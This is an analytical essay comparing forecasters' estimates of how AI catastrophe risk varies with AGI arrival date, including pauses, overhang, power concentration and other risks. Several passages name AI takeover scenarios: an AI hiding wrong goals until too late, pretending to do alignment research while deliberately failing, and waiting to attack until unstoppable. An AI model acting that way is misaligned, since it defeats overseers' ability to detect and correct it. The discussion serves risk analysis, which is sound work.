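The simplest argument for a falling curve is that safety researchers would have more time to work. McAleese, whose estimate starts at 50% for 2022 and falls by one percentage point a year, thought researchers would probably make the easiest discoveries first, which would slow their later progress. But he also expected more people to join the field, and their work to become more useful as they learned what kind of AI they had to make safe. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so that researchers would solve the problem in about fifty years.

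A reviewer doubted that lowering the risk from 50% to 49% would take about as long as lowering it from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that he might have underestimated how much harder later discoveries would be. If each year's work instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year would still lower it by one percentage point, but the risk after fifty years would be 18% rather than zero. That curve falls fastest at the start, as the typical curve in Lifland's poll did.

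In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more detailed account of why alignment takes time. He argued that researchers can't rely on fixing each fault as it appears, because a capable AI system with the wrong goals might realise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it was too late to correct them. He also argued that developers will probably change their methods several times before they reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and may have to stop and repeat work after each change. Some safety measures will also use computing power, which will lengthen training.

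Kokotajlo thought that all this would surely take more than three months and probably more than a year. He doubted that humans working alone could do it even in a decade. But he found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as capable as human ones and thinking a hundred times as fast, could do it in a few years if humans could build them first.

### Kokotajlo's estimates in 2022 and 2026

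Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In the same interview, he said that AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. But he gave only about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the world followed a plan he and his colleagues had just published.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents that plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power among more companies and countries. Its authors gave something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

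In Lifland's poll, Kokotajlo had put the risk at 90% if AGI arrived in 2025–2030, 75% if in the 2030s and 50% if in 2040–2060. His newer answer for an early arrival, "more likely than not", could mean 55% or 90%, so it is unclear whether his view changed. The difference between his old 50% and his new 15% does not show that he had become much less worried about late AGI.

One reason is the date. In the plan, AI surpasses the top human experts by the mid-2030s, and governments then hold it at that level for several years. By most definitions that AI is already AGI, so the matching figure from 2022 is 75%. The other reason is that the poll didn't specify why AGI arrived when it did, while the 15% assumes a well-run agreement. Suppose that a fifth of the worlds with AGI in the 2030s followed such an agreement and had a 15% risk. If the other worlds had a 90% risk, the average would be

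(0.20 × 15%) + (0.80 × 90%) = 75%

Kokotajlo could therefore have held both views at once. The new figure shows how much he thinks a good agreement would help, but it doesn't show that his curve has moved.

### A bigger field and better-prepared governments

Forethought argued in January 2026 that an AI takeover is probably less likely if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. One reason it gave is that more people would be working on the problem. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that pace it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. Researchers could also draw on eight more years of progress in subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

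Forethought expects a later arrival to bring a slower takeoff, which would also make several safety methods work better. Developers hope to use weaker AI systems they trust to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect important computers from attack. A weaker system can do this only if it isn't too far behind the stronger one, so a sudden jump in ability could make it useless.

Governments might also use the time. Earlier in 2022, Kokotajlo described to Paul Christiano a possible 2035 in which people are still in control, although cheap and impressive AI is reshaping the economy. In this scenario, small disasters have served as warnings, policymakers understand the danger, and ten times as many excellent researchers have at least five years' experience. He gave humanity a better than even chance if the most dramatic changes were still more than five years away at that point.

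More time doesn't guarantee such warnings, however. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, published in 2026, Scott Alexander gives only a 50% chance that, before it is too late to stop AI, an AI disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic did. Companies could dismiss smaller accidents as ordinary software faults. An AI system clever enough to plan a major attack might also wait until nobody could resist it.

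### Alexander's nearly flat estimate

Alexander expects a long pause in AI development to change his risk estimate very little. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He puts the chance of doom at 20%, where doom means that the first AI systems humanity can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity.

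His estimate for existential catastrophe in the broader sense is 44%. He sees a 20% chance that those first systems eliminate humanity and, if they don't, a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a cruel dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence (20% + 80% × 30% = 44%).

Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the danger, his 20% risk estimate should fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20%, mainly because he thinks a pause would help alignment research a little but would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries. He also thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were safer to begin with, since longer timelines and more warning shots raise the chances of both a pause and successful alignment.

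His other estimates suggest a less flat curve. He thinks a very good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. A long pause should help companies get the first kind of team. He also admits 20% is a rounded figure and that he may be too attached to it. His real estimate is a few points higher without a pause, and a few points lower if he allows for the chance of one.

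If "a few" means two, the risk is 22% without a pause and 18% overall. Since he gives a pause a 40% chance, the risk with a pause, x, must satisfy

(0.60 × 22%) + (0.40 × x) = 18%

This makes x 12%, just over half the risk without a pause. Some of that ten-point gap would come from the pause itself, and some from pauses being more likely in safer worlds. His numbers don't show how much comes from each.

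### When the important work happens late

Another argument for a flat curve is that AI could solve the alignment problem. Alexander imagines the least capable AI that could do so. It might be no cleverer than the best human researchers, since companies could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries. If that AI arrives before any AI that could overpower humanity, it can solve the problem in time. The risk would then depend on the order in which the two arrive, which could be the same in 2030 as in 2050.

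In many versions of Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. His own curve isn't flat, since he assumes that safety work steadily lowers the risk. But a forecaster who thinks a year of safety research with AGI at hand is worth many years without it has little reason to care whether that year is 2031 or 2051.

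Alexander himself raises the main objection, that an AI system with bad goals could pretend to do alignment research and deliberately fail. Companies also have less reason to train AI to answer the philosophical questions involved in alignment than to answer questions about programming. On Kokotajlo's account, people would need AI researchers that really were trustworthy, and would then have to let them work for years. That might not be possible if advanced AI arrived early, in the middle of a race.

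Forecasters could also have flat curves because they think alignment is easy, as in the first of Lifland's three routes. If ordinary precautions are enough, extra decades of research would make AI only a little safer. Alexander sees current language models as some evidence that alignment is easy, because they seem surprisingly friendly and understand human values well. But if the friendliness comes from training on human writing, as Forethought suggests, it might not carry over to AI built by another method in 2045.

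At the opposite extreme, a forecaster's curve could be flat because they think people are almost certain to fail at any date. Bostrom attributes something close to this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. But he adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. Their risk curve would presumably stay near 100% for decades and start to fall only once such people had grown up and solved the problem. A poll that treats every date after 2060 as one period would average the flat and falling parts of that curve.

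### More computing power and more competitors

Kokotajlo wants a long delay but worries about overhang, the computing power that would build up during it. If governments agreed to stop AI from rapidly improving itself and the agreement later collapsed, he expects developers would resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

His solution is to make the build-up reversible. If the agreement failed, governments would destroy the data centres they had allowed since signing it, putting everyone roughly back where they started. This would work if both sides did it, but each government would have a strong reason to cheat or wait, because it would have to give up much of its computing power just as its rival was preparing to race.

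Alexander worries more about the spread of knowledge, because small groups outside American and Chinese control might be able to build dangerous AI as chips and methods improve. He is therefore less optimistic about a complete stop than about a slowdown, though he thinks a well-designed stop could still gain 20 to 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues reply that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. They argue that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with legal projects.

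They also want more competitors, as long as everyone can see what the others are doing. If dozens of companies in many countries can sell equally good AI, none of them can easily use it to rig elections or seize power. Extra competitors may therefore lower the risk if they work openly under common rules, but raise it if they work secretly outside them.

### Less careful leaders

In 2022, Lifland worried that later leaders might not care about alignment, and Forethought raises a similar concern in its note. Today's leading companies are fairly likely to adopt the ideas of the AI safety researchers who work at or with them. If advanced AI arrives late, a government project or a Chinese company could be in the lead instead, and those researchers would probably have less influence over either one.

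Mia and Will also estimated the chance that fewer than twenty people will control nearly all the world's resources within about a century, assuming AI itself hasn't taken over. Mia's estimate depends on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage and how likely a small group is then to seize control. She puts that likelihood at about 50% if China gains the advantage, whatever the date. If the United States gains it, she puts it at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045.

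| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from an American advantage | 85% × 22% = 19% | 55% × 10% = 6% | 35% × 7% = 2% |
| Contribution from a Chinese advantage | 10% × 50% = 5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Sum of the two | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| Mia's own estimate | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Will's own estimate | 20% | 14% | 20% |

Both contributors' estimates fall and then rise. A later arrival makes an American coup less likely, because takeoff would probably be slower and the world better prepared. But it also makes a Chinese lead more likely, and after 2035 this outweighs the benefit.

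The rise depends heavily on the 50% figure for China, which is a political judgement. If Mia had used 20% instead, the sums would be 21%, 12% and 12%, and almost all of the increase after 2035 would disappear.

Even with Mia's original figures, the overall risk needn't rise. If the risk of AI takeover were 30% for arrival in 2027, 20% for 2035 and 15% for 2045, adding her estimates for concentrated power and for other catastrophes, such as war, would give a total risk of 48%, 39% and 39%. Delaying arrival from 2027 to 2035 would reduce the total risk, but delaying it another ten years would not, even though the risk of takeover would still be falling.

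### Dangers from other causes

A long wait for AGI also leaves more time for unrelated disasters. For a thirty-year pause, Alexander guesses a 5% chance each that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, that it does so with nuclear weapons, and that society declines beyond recovery. These risks don't make AGI itself more dangerous, so a risk curve for AI catastrophe should exclude them, but they matter when deciding whether to wait because a safe superintelligence might prevent them.

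McAleese would accept a year's delay if it raised other existential risks by less than the one percentage point it took off the risk from AI. By Alexander's figures, each year of delay adds about half a point of other existential risk. On McAleese's curve, a thirty-year pause would therefore remove 30 points of AI risk and add about 15 points of other risk, which would make it worthwhile unless the pause lowered AI risk by only a few points, as Alexander suggests. Alexander still thinks a thirty-year pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might prevent lesser disasters such as dictatorship and partly because it might end early. He considers a five-year pause an easy choice.

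Bostrom also prefers short delays because he considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his basic model, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research goes slowly. So someone can believe that later AGI would be safer and still want it fairly soon.

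### Which reasons would apply to a deliberate delay

The reasons that concern time itself would also apply if advanced AI were deliberately delayed, but those that rely on a late date being a sign of something else might not.

| Reason | Direction of curve | Time itself, or a sign of something else? |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research and more researchers | Falling | Time, if people use it well |
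| Governments with more experience of AI | Falling | Mostly time, but a late arrival might also be a sign that governments were already capable of restraint |
| Slower takeoff | Falling | Mostly a sign that each improvement in AI is difficult |
| AI does most alignment research shortly before superintelligence | Flat | Neither, unless the time available at that stage varies with the date |
| More computing power | Rising | Time, unless the cause of the delay also limits chips |
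| More countries and groups able to build AGI | Rising | Time |
| AGI built by less safe methods | Rising | A sign that today's methods weren't enough |
| Leaders who care less about safety | Rising | Time for others to overtake today's leaders, and a sign of who succeeded |

The AI Futures Project's plan would change little besides the arrival date of superintelligence, which would have come in 2030 without the agreement. Researchers and governments would gain ten years, but governments would have to keep takeoff slow themselves by banning rapid self-improvement and limiting computing power for as long as the agreement lasted.
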